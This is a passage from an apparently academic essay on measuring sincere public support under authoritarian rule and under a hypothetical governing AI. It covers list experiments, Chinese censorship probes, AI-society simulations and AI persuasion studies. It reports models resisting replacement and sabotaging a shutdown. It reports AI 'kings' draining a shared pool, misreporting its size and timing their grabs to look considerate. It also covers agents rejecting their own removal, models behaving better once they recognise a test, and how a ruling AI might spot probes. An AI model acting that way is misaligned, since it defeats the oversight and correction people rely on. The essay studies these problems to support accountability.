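Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves roughly nothing in March 2021 and 7 points in June 2022, and the second figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The subtraction also assumes that deflation is the same for both men. The team accepts that it may differ from one politician to another, in which case these lists cannot measure anyone's popularity. The team thinks Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but does not rule out some concealment.

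Artificial deflation also casts doubt on older results. Across 21 studies, Blair and colleagues found that people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points on average. They treated the whole gap between direct and list answers as concealment, so their figure will be too high if people undercounted on the longer lists.

### Trust in the Chinese government

Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 people in China online between April and June 2018. One group said how many of four kinds of people they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group's list also included the central government, and a third group's included their city or county government. Trust in the central government was 90.4% when measured by a direct question and 76.7% when estimated from the lists. For local government, the figures were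 72.3% and 67%. Deflation does not obviously explain why the gap was larger for the central government, because the two lists that included a government were equally long. Chance might explain it, since only 1,602 people were split among the three groups.

The survey took place soon after China removed its presidential term limit. Among respondents who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported the removal. The list estimate of support was 22.6 points lower, but it was too imprecise to show that most people opposed the removal.

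Two online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 respondents, found wider gaps between direct answers and list estimates. In June, 94% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while the list estimate of his support was between 65% and 70%. Of those who said directly that they would not join a protest, only 8% gave fear as the reason. The list estimate was that nearly 40% of respondents stayed away from protests out of fear.

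Artificial deflation might explain the lower support for Xi, but it would have made the figure for fear smaller, not larger. Careless answers could in principle explain both. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 if the range is 0 to 3 and 2 if it is 0 to 4. This adds half a point to the difference whatever they think, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. But more than half the respondents would have had to answer at random to bring 94% down to 70%, and leaving out those who seemed inattentive made little difference to the results, so much of the gap is probably real.

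### Shanghai before and after a purge

Jiang and Yang, in *Lying or Believing*, looked for concealment in an ordinary survey without lists. On the evening of 25 September 2006, Chinese television announced the dismissal of Chen Liangyu, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, for corruption. Chen had been popular in the city, and foreign media attributed his fall to a power struggle. Renmin University happened to be conducting its national social survey at the time, and its interviewers spoke to 119 people in Shanghai before the announcement and 281 after.

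Jiang and Yang compared answers to two sets of three questions. The first set openly tested loyalty, for example by asking whether "following the government can never be wrong". The second, less obviously political, covered how happy people were, whether the courts always agreed with the government on major cases, and who had benefited most in the last ten years. To allow for nationwide changes, Jiang and Yang compared the Shanghai answers with those from other provinces over the same weeks.

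After the announcement, expressed support in Shanghai rose by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. An index of the three indirect questions, which Jiang and Yang call actual support, fell by 50% to 60% of a standard deviation. The gap between the two widened most among the wealthy, the highly educated, frequent internet users, public employees and the generation that grew up during the Cultural Revolution. Jiang and Yang had expected this gap among people who could hear another version of events and had something to lose. Shanghai residents also expressed more support to older interviewers, whom they might have taken for officials.

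However, two answers can seem to conflict even when both are honest. A loyal party member can sincerely believe that courts follow the government and that they ought to. A shopkeeper may approve of Chen's dismissal and still be unhappy because she expects Beijing to put pressure on the city next. Consistent answers don't prove honesty either, since a careful person will give the safe answer every time.

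Jiang and Yang found that, after the purge, people who expressed more support than their background would predict tended to score lower than predicted on the indirect questions. They found no clear link of this kind before the purge. This makes it less likely that one group became more loyal while another became unhappier, but it does not rule out the cases of the party member or the shopkeeper.

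### Distrust and refusal

According to Blair and colleagues, fear or embarrassment distorts an answer only if the respondent has a person or body in mind, believes it can work out the answer, thinks it prefers a certain answer, and expects that they or others will suffer for giving a different one. The list experiment addresses only the second condition, and only if the respondent trusts the method. Interviewers in China have seen people count the items off on their fingers. In the 2020 surveys, the list estimates of support fell further when the question mentioned the leadership less directly, which suggests that some people were still on their guard. However, *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that the Communist Party was connected with the survey. Perhaps they were not worried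 about the party, or perhaps they had already assumed it was involved.

A well-informed government could also work out a person's answer to the sensitive item from their count. In 2015, Frye's team used a placebo list of personal characteristics: male, female, married, over 55. Anyone with a population register could predict each person's count on that list. "I consider myself a sports fan" is a safer item than "I attend a sports match once a week" because somebody could check attendance.

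Even partial knowledge helps. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that the woman who answered "two" disapproves of it. From her shopping and television records it is 90% sure that two of the three harmless statements are true of her, and it gives a 10% chance to only one being true. If she disapproves, her "two" means that two harmless statements are true. If she approves, only one is. Provided that her tastes are unrelated to her politics, Bayes' rule gives

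$$P(\text{disapproves} \mid \text{"two"}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 0.86$$

Her answer has raised the government's estimate that she disapproves from 40% to 86%, although she said nothing about politics.

Lists also cannot measure the views of people who refuse to take part. Cooperation rates in the Levada surveys of 2020 to 2022 ranged from 43% to 54%. In November 2020 the rate was 45%, and 63% of respondents supported Putin. If only 40% of the people who did not take part supported him, support in the whole population was about 50%. Nobody knows the actual figure for those who refused, and many of them may just have been busy.

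Pollsters can learn something by making it easy to decline a single question. Re: Russia (2025) reports a series of polls on the war in Ukraine that offered "do not want to answer" as an option. Declared support fell from about 62% in spring 2022 to about 50% in October 2025. The other half did not feel obliged to declare support, though not all of them were opponents.

In China, the authorities can stop researchers from asking a question at all. Jiang and Yang note that organisers must register any survey with political content, that only qualified institutions may run one, and that some topics are forbidden.

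### What a gap of zero leaves open

A large gap that remains after a placebo check is good evidence that people do not feel safe stating their view, though some of the gap may reflect deference. Nicholson and Huang found that people who are more careful about the impression they make overstated their trust in the central government more. This trait made no difference to answers about local government or the term limit, so fear seems the more likely explanation there.

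The absence of a gap between direct answers and list estimates is easier to misread, because it doesn't show that people can act on their opinions. In February and March 2021, 20% to 22% of respondents told Levada directly that they supported Navalny, and the three list estimates were between 15% and 23%. Artificial deflation may have lowered the list estimates and hidden some further support, but at least a fifth of respondents were willing to tell an interviewer that they supported him. He was under arrest at the time, and his supporters' protests had ended in mass detentions, so they had little effective capacity to act on that support.

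A sincere answer also doesn't show where the opinion came from. Frye and colleagues pointed out that pro-Kremlin media might have shaped the support they measured. In experiments within four other Russian surveys, information about Putin's popularity changed how many respondents supported him, and list experiments indicated that the change was genuine. Published approval ratings may therefore produce some of the approval that later polls record.

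### List experiments under a governing AI

A list experiment protects people only while the ruler cannot work out an individual's answer. A governing AI that handled everyone's purchases, messages and medical records might know enough about their habits to infer most people's answers from their counts, or might predict their opinion of it without any survey. Once people believed this, they would answer lists as cautiously as direct questions, and the gap between the two results would shrink towards zero, making their support look sincere. A secret paper ballot would be safer, because nobody could link a slip to a voter, however much they knew about her. Interviewers from an independent body could offer similar protection if they kept the answers where the AI could not read them. Either method might restore an honest measure of opinion, since a woman who expects the AI to guess her views anyway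 runs no extra risk by voting as she thinks. But neither would stop the AI from acting on its guess. Preventing that would require limits on what data the AI may hold about her, or on what it may do to someone it believes to be an opponent.

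## Test posts and petitions in China, and the same method applied to AI

Besides surveying people's opinions of a government, researchers can probe how it responds when people express them. Economists have long probed employers by sending matched job applications under different names and counting the replies. Because the researcher writes each probe, she can change one thing at a time and see whether the response changes. Two teams did this in China, one by writing social media posts and the other by asking county governments for help with a welfare payment.

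### What the censors deleted

The first team, King, Pan and Roberts, began by tracking other people's posts. Chinese websites usually published posts before censors, many of whom worked for the sites, read them. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), the team used software to copy posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011 before the censors reached them, and later to check whether each post was still there. The team collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

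The censors removed about 13% of all posts, mostly within 24 hours. The political sensitivity of a topic mattered less than one might expect. Censors removed 24% of posts on topics that the team had rated highly sensitive, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, but also 16% on topics of low sensitivity, such as a popular video game. (Both figures exceed the average because the team chose topics that had already attracted public discussion.)

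The pattern was clearer in bursts, which are sudden surges of posts about one event. The team found 87 bursts and sorted the events by type. One type had what they called collective action potential, meaning that the event involved a protest or an organised crowd, concerned someone who had organised one before, or touched on nationalist feeling that had led to protest in the past. For each burst, the team took the percentage of posts deleted during it and subtracted the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for government policies and −4 for other news.

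Censors could delete a post even if it was loyal to the government. On a local website in Wenzhou, they deleted every post supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner. The central government backed him, but he had a record of organising people, which is probably why censors deleted the posts. They also deleted many posts about a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it had set off a rush to buy salt after the Fukushima nuclear accident.

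The censors tolerated other material, so a blogger could complain about higher electricity prices at little extra risk of deletion. The two exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors themselves.

### Writing 1,200 posts

Many Chinese websites automatically hold some posts for a censor to read before publication, so anyone who studies only published posts will miss the ones the censor rejects. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, therefore opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own between April and July 2013. Native speakers wrote every post by hand and modelled it on real ones.

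Some posts concerned four events with collective action potential. In one, villagers in Panxu had protested in the streets over farmland that officials had taken for a golf course. The others were the funeral of a young mother who had set herself on fire in protest over Tibet, a deadly clash in Xinjiang, and an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment. The comparison posts covered events such as a rental tax, fines for driving through yellow lights, and the investigation of a provincial vice governor. For every event, some posts supported the government and others attacked it.

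Each account submitted one post about a protest event and one about a policy event. One post supported the government and the other criticised it, so no account took both sides on the same event. The team randomised which post was supportive, the order of the posts and the events they discussed. Differences in deletion should therefore come from what the posts said rather than from the apparent author or the site.

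Writing about a protest event raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Whether the post supported or attacked the government made no clear difference. The estimated censorship rate was higher for supportive posts in six of the 12 events and higher for critical posts in the other six, but nearly all of these differences could be due to chance.

Automatic review was common but imprecise. Of the 100 sites, 66 used it on at least some posts. It flagged 40% of the team's submissions, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of all the team's posts were never published. The filters mostly matched keywords. If anything, they held back more supportive posts than critical ones, partly because posts praising the campaign against corruption used the word "corruption" more often. The bias against posts about protest came from the human censors,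 who read the posts afterwards.

King and colleagues also set up a social media site that only they could use. They rented server space, installed popular forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy the government. The staff had no reason to be evasive, since their job was to answer customers. They recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, and the team used this ratio to estimate that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. Firms could choose their own methods, and many were unsure exactly what the government required. The team suggests that this vagueness may sometimes have helped control people, because they are more cautious when they don't know exactly what is forbidden.

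The team then tested the rule's limits. Censors removed posts about the annual 1 July march in Hong Kong, outside the mainland, about as often as ordinary posts. The same was true of posts about a protest that spread only online. In December 2013 President Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant, and people used the news to argue about corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. Censors removed 18% of the posts that criticised him and 14% of those that supported him, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

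### How safe the critics were

Other scholars disputed the idea that Chinese censors tolerated criticism. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, contrasts this idea with Tai's (2014) view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both accounts can explain the censorship of a large protest, so it is hard to tell them apart in such cases. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, reopened the question by considering government consultations. A government that asks for comments on a draft policy will receive critical ones. If many of the critical posts in a sample are such comments, the fact that censors left them up shows only that people may criticise when invited.

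That objection applies less to the 2014 experiment, because the researchers chose the topics and wrote the posts. Its main weakness is that critics can face more than deletion. The team's bloggers were invented, so nobody could arrest them, dismiss them from their jobs or visit their parents. King and colleagues acknowledged in their first study that violence, threats and the self-censorship these produce were probably its most important omissions. A surviving post therefore doesn't show that a real author would have been safe, and posts from 2011 to 2013 cannot show what Chinese censors remove today.

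### Asking 2,103 counties for help

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested officials instead of censors. Most Chinese counties had a website where citizens could post questions and complaints, and staff regularly sent summaries to the county's leaders. The team posted a request in 2,103 counties, written as if by a citizen who wanted help obtaining Dibao, a cash payment for people on low incomes. They randomly assigned each county one of four versions of the request and checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

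| What the citizen added to the request | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About a third of counties replied |
| A vague threat of collective action | Replies rose by 8 to 10 percentage points |
| A threat to tell higher levels of government | Replies rose by 8 to 10 percentage points |
| A claim to be a loyal, long-standing party member | No clear increase |

Both threats also led officials to give more direct information. The threat of collective action made them more likely to reply publicly, where other citizens could read the answer, but the threat to inform superiors did not. Officials seem to have responded more to threats than to claims of loyalty, but they may not have believed those claims, since anyone can say they are a loyal party member on a web forum.

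A reply was also a low bar, since Chen and colleagues counted any answer written by a person, even a request for more details. Nobody received a payment because of the experiment. They cite a 2013 survey in 29 provincial capitals that comes closer to measuring results. About 10% of residents had complained or made a suggestion to their local government, and 55% of those said it had helped with their problem.

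### Free to complain but not to organise

The two sets of experiments are easy to reconcile. Leaders in the capital want to know which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and King and colleagues argue that open criticism tells them. Separate complaints do not threaten those leaders unless the complainants join forces. A government can therefore tolerate harsh criticism, answer letters, replace bad officials and make small concessions while preventing people from acting together. Someone who tested such a government by sending in individual complaints would get a misleadingly favourable picture.

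The county results also suggest that a ban on organising weakens individual complaints. Officials replied more often when a petitioner hinted at collective action, so people who never protest may benefit from the chance that somebody will. If the authorities could stop every gathering, officials would lose that reason to reply, even if the forums stayed open under the same rules.

To check the guarantee in the governing AI's annual report, the visitor would therefore need to complain privately, criticize the AI publicly, criticize the office that handles objections, and try to bring complainants together. She could not infer the response to one of these from the response to another.

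### Language models with power over other models

There is no governing AI to test, so researchers have put language models into small simulated societies and given some of them power over others. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) cites earlier studies in which models resisted being replaced and sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model.

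Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, built a game called SovSim, in which four copies of the same model share a pool of $120. In each of up to 12 rounds, the players take money out and whatever remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. There are four versions:

- All four players are equal, and each can take up to $30 a round.
- One player, the boss, has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what the others took.
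- A king replaces the boss and can take everything that is left.
- The king alone knows how much the pool holds, and can tell the others any figure.

Suppose the king's three subjects take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king also takes $15, the remaining $60 doubles and the pool is full again. If it takes $66, only $9 remains and the game ends.

Borah tested eleven models. The table gives the results for six of them, which played each version five times.

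| Version | Games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Equal players | 27 of 30 |
| Boss | 14 of 30 |
| King | 7 of 30 |
| King who can misreport the pool | 4 of 30 |

The models differed widely. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every game as boss and in none as king, while GPT-4o kept it going in all five of its games as king. But in games that GPT-4o and another model, o3, played to the end, the king took very little for the first eleven rounds, which would have looked considerate to an observer, and then took a large share in the final round. Under the scoring rules, each extra $3 the king took raised the king's score by a quarter of a point and lowered every subject's by three quarters of a point.

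The subjects in SovSim cannot vote, appeal or remove the king, so the game measures how models use power that nobody can contest. Rehm's simulation, GovSim-SelfGovern, adds a way to object. Five AI agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. They can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal, shows the agents a preview of its effects, and puts it to a majority vote. A law can limit catches, redistribute savings or expel a member.

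When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of communities that lasted without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the harshest version, where the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round to agents who needed 35, nearly every community failed with or without laws.

The agents often proposed to expel somebody but rarely agreed to it. Of 2,171 proposals, 16.9% were expulsions whose preview named the victim, and only 1.6% of those passed. In the harshest version, every expulsion went through when Rehm let one agent make law without a vote, compared with 3.4% under majority rule. Voting therefore protected members, but how well it did so depended on what the voters saw. Rehm varied only the timing and preview of a single expulsion law. It passed 8% of the time when the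 preview named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen in some later crisis, so the preview showed nobody leaving. Letting the voters read the full program did not close the gap.

Rehm also tested whether agents would accept their own removal, which resembles asking a ruler to step down. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, voted for its own expulsion bills 85% of the time when they turned out to remove another agent and 3% of the time when they turned out to remove it. But in a separate test across all eight models, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise acceptance of self-removal from 2.5% to 91%. So an official who asked an AI whether it would give up power could get either answer, depending on how she phrased the question.

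An agent's behavior also depends on the other agents around it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents could pass rules and punish one another if 70% of the voters agreed. The towns began with the same roles and conditions and differed only in which models ran the agents, yet some settled into stable deliberation and at least one lost its whole population. Agents in the mixed-model town also behaved differently from agents running on the same models in single-model towns. A laboratory test of one model may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act among other models.

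These societies were very different from a country. Their subjects were other language models, no person lost a home or a job, and SovSim's four players had no courts, press or police. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were well behind the best available by 2026. The experiments are a reason to distrust good behaviour that researchers have observed under one set of rules, but they don't show how often a governing AI would suppress human objections.

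### When the AI recognises the probe

A probe works only if the ruler treats it like a real objection. AI researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", and it may change how the model behaves. In mid-2025, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues, measured how well models could tell test material from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit, and that it generally behaved unusually well after noticing one. The 13% is a minimum, since a model can notice a test without saying so. Both measurements predate the models of 2026, which may well be better at recognizing tests.

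Some arithmetic shows how quickly recognition spoils a probe. Suppose the visitor thinks it equally likely that the AI is tolerant or suppressive. A tolerant AI leaves every objection alone. A suppressive one blocks 90% of the objections it believes to be real, but lets through every probe it recognises, which it does with probability $r$. She sends one probe and nothing bad happens. Bayes' rule then gives

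$$P(\text{tolerant} \mid \text{no reprisal}) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,[\,r + 0.1(1 - r)\,]} = \frac{1}{1.1 + 0.9r}$$

Her estimate rises from 50% to 91% if the AI never recognises probes, to 65% if it recognises half of them, and to only 51% if it recognises 95%. Sending more probes helps if the AI misses some of them at random, but not if the same clue gives them all away. A failed probe is still informative, because an AI that blocks an objection has broken its guarantee whether or not it suspected a test.

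The researchers in China also had to avoid detection. King and colleagues made every post unique, imitated real discussions and saw no sign that anyone suspected them. But they only had to get past keyword filters and busy employees. A governing AI with records on the whole population would notice a complainant who had no earlier records.

### Unannounced probes and real disputes

One remedy is for an independent body to send probes at irregular times without telling the AI or the people who run it, much as auditors might plant errors to check whether human reviewers are paying attention. If the AI could not tell the probes from real objections, it would have a reason to treat every objection properly, provided that somebody could hold it to account for failing a probe. But it would be difficult to hide invented complainants from an AI that keeps the population register, and real volunteers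 would face any reprisals.

Studying genuine disputes avoids the risk that the AI will recognise a test, because someone like a tenant who has lost her allowance has a real history and a real grievance. An independent office could record each objection the day someone makes it, track what happens to the objection and the person, and compare complaints from individuals with those from groups. But people choose which disputes to pursue. The most frightened will stay silent, and groups may form only around the worst decisions, so a difference in outcomes could reflect the cases rather than how the AI treats organising.

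Researchers could still get some of the benefits of an experiment by randomising help instead of complaints. Suppose 2,000 people already want to challenge a decision, and the office offers free legal advice to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. If the people with advisers win far more often, many of the others probably lost because they lacked the means to make their case. The method still leaves out anyone too afraid to come forward, and it would show little about how the AI treats organised opposition unless some of the advice went to groups.

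Probing also raises ethical problems because it deceives the people who receive the probes and can harm others. King and colleagues had approval from their university's ethics board and also made it a rule to avoid disturbing the system they were studying wherever possible. Chen and colleagues asked only for information, and chose welfare because citizens often asked about it. An unusual request might have made officials suspicious of later, genuine ones. Even so, each reply took time that staff could have spent on a real applicant, and county officials who took a hint of protest seriously might have looked for the people behind it.

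Calling for people to gather would be the most informative test of a governing AI, but also the most dangerous, because real people might turn up and the AI might punish them or add them to a list of opponents. King and colleagues wrote posts about protests that had already happened, which tested the censors without bringing anybody onto the streets. Under a governing AI, it would be safer to follow groups that are already organising for their own reasons, with their agreement, and to keep a record the AI cannot alter of what happens to their members.

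## Persuasion by AI systems: when disagreement disappears

List experiments can reveal objections that people hide, and probes can reveal objections that a ruler suppresses, but neither method finds anything if nobody objects. Suppose the governing AI cuts the housing allowance, spends a month discussing the cut with every resident, and then wins 90% approval in a secret ballot. The residents' private opinions have changed along with their public ones, so this is not preference falsification. The ballot result would be the same whether the AI gave them a good argument or talked them out of a justified complaint.

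### Power over what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). Many political scientists at the time measured power by recording who won open disputes, and their critics pointed out that powerful people also keep disputes off the agenda. Lukes thought that both groups were looking only for grievances people already had. He argued that the most effective use of power is to shape what people know and want so that they never form the grievance. This "third dimension" of power is hard to observe. If a woman says she is content, an outsider who insists that someone has wronged her needs better evidence than his own view of what she should want.

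In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa looked for such evidence in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. A British-owned company had held most of the valley's land since the late nineteenth century. The residents were poor but seldom challenged the company or the local politicians. Many miners also stayed loyal to union leaders who served them badly.

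Gaventa studied what people did when the power over them weakened. If they soon made demands, and fell silent again once that power recovered, contentment was a poor explanation for their silence. In the early 1930s, during a slump in the coal industry and after the established union had lost its influence, miners in the area joined a Communist-led union and went on strike. Dismissals, violence and a campaign against the union's atheism defeated them, and people fell silent again. In the 1970s, residents with help from outside organisers began to protest about strip mining and the low taxes the company paid on its land.

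These episodes are imperfect evidence because the organisers were also persuaders, and a sceptic could say that they had created the grievances. People may also stay quiet long after the power over them has weakened because, as Gaventa argued, repeated defeat teaches them to expect more defeat.

People's preferences can also shift to fit the available options without a ruler's involvement. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive if the person doesn't notice the shift. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. To distinguish adaptation from learning, Elster suggested seeing what happens when the options change back. Suppose a man moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If he returns and soon prefers the village again, he has been adapting to wherever he lives. If he still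 prefers the city, he has probably learned something about both. A visitor could likewise reopen an option that the governing AI had closed and see whether people wanted it again. This test could mislead, though, because the effects of skilled persuasion might last as long as those of learning, and people also forget things they have learned.

### How AI compares with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control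 group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders were well placed to succeed. The elite debaters, for example, had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
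|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers by 7 pence.

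The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when claims were false, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

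Earlier experiments supported the same conclusion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to supply facts and evidence, could add much more, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results suggest that a ruler would not need a file on each citizen to change opinions. However, both sets of experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and people who avoid such conversations may be harder to persuade.

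### How long the change lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes replied. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up. In the 2025 experiments, by comparison, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

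One conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but a governing AI could have hundreds with each person. If the 1.9 points remaining from each conversation added up, ten conversations about the same issue would leave a change of 19 points several months later. If each conversation only renewed the effect of the last, the change would stay at or below about 13 points, and the AI would have to keep talking to people to maintain it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

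### When people ask the AI to judge for them

The models in those experiments had instructions to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines how people ordinarily use an AI assistant, based on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They define a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

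Transcripts seldom reveal a person's real values, so the team mostly used another AI model to grade conversations for their potential to distort the person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Anthropic reports severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 conversation in 1,300, value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and actions in 1 in 6,000. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. People usually asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong" or "what should I do", and rarely argued with the answer.

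In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that people had acted or judged against their own values, and some of these people expressed regret. But people who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave higher ratings than average, so a satisfaction survey would have counted them as satisfied.

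These figures are rough because the graders saw one conversation at a time and could not see what happened to people afterwards, and because people who rate conversations may not be typical users. In the main sample, the team found no case in which someone's value judgments had clearly been distorted. Such cases may be rare, or people whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about.

### Good argument or lost capacity?

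People often change their minds for good reasons. If the AI shows residents that the housing allowance was driving up rents, and it is right, they have good reason to agree. If we treated every lost objection as a loss of freedom, we would have to object to teaching and medical advice too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, provided that the information is accurate and people can absorb it. An AI can also encourage people to question their own views. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, found that a reflective conversation with an AI increased participants' intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect had not faded after 14 days. But people who readily doubt themselves may also be easier to persuade.

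The philosopher Bernard Williams held in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a ruler's justification does not count in its favour if the power being justified produced that acceptance. On this view, the visitor could not treat the 90% vote as support for the AI's right to rule without knowing how the AI had obtained it. But Williams had coercive power in mind, and it is doubtful whether a conversation that a resident can end whenever she likes counts as coercion.

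It matters whether a person persuaded by an AI could still object if she had reason to. Suppose the AI persuades residents to vote for a housing measure by arguing that it will stop rents from rising, but rents keep rising. A resident who followed the argument can see that its prediction failed and change her mind. A resident who simply came to trust the AI about housing has lost that ability to dissent, and may accept its next explanation just as readily.

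One proposed way to distinguish conviction from manipulation is to check whether the persuader told the truth, which fact-checkers can do without knowing anything about the listener's mind. Truth and persuasion can go together. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. But an AI could mislead people using only true statements, by choosing which ones to tell them.

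Access to rival sources would help expose that kind of selection. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes people writing with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. They accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. People may also have little desire to look elsewhere. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), only 15% of people whose writing assistant contradicted their opinions said it lacked knowledge or expertise. Experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human next time.

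The philosopher John Christman proposed asking whether a person would object to the way she formed her view if she knew how it had happened. Relying on her own judgment respects her more than relying on an outsider's, but the same influence may have shaped her answer. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which researchers warned some of 669 writers about how AI text might misrepresent them, for instance by making their political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI's paragraphs or preferred them to their own. Perhaps they thought clearer prose was worth some distortion. A general warning is also weaker than showing someone exactly how an AI changed her mind.

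The law might not have to settle this dispute. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) argues for a constitutional right to resist systems that impose orthodoxy or erode conscience. Anyone invoking the right would need to show only a credible threat of interference, not proof of harm. A citizen would therefore not have to prove that an AI had manipulated her, but if it had, she might see no reason to use the right.

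### Keeping some people away from the AI

Researchers measure persuasion by comparing two similar groups of people, one that had a conversation and one that did not. A society could do this on a larger scale. Suppose 10,000 volunteers let a lottery decide whether the AI may discuss public policy with them for a year. The excluded half still use its services but get their news and political advice from people. After the year, 80% of those who talked to the AI about policy approve of an allowance cut, compared with 62% of the others.

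The 18-point difference measures the AI's influence but does not show whether that influence was legitimate. To investigate, the organisers could invite both halves to spend a weekend hearing critics and defenders of the cut. If approval among those who had talked to the AI fell to about 62%, their agreement had probably depended on hearing only one side. If approval among the others rose towards 80%, the case for the cut would have persuaded people who had also heard its critics.

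The excluded group must really be out of the AI's reach. If its arguments spread through neighbours and raise approval in that group from 50% to 62%, the AI has moved opinion by 30 points while the comparison shows only 18. The groups must also be large. Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a lasting change of 1.9 points, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30. The number of people needed in each group is

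$$n \approx \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 30^2}{1.9^2} \approx 3{,}900$$

### Recording values beforehand

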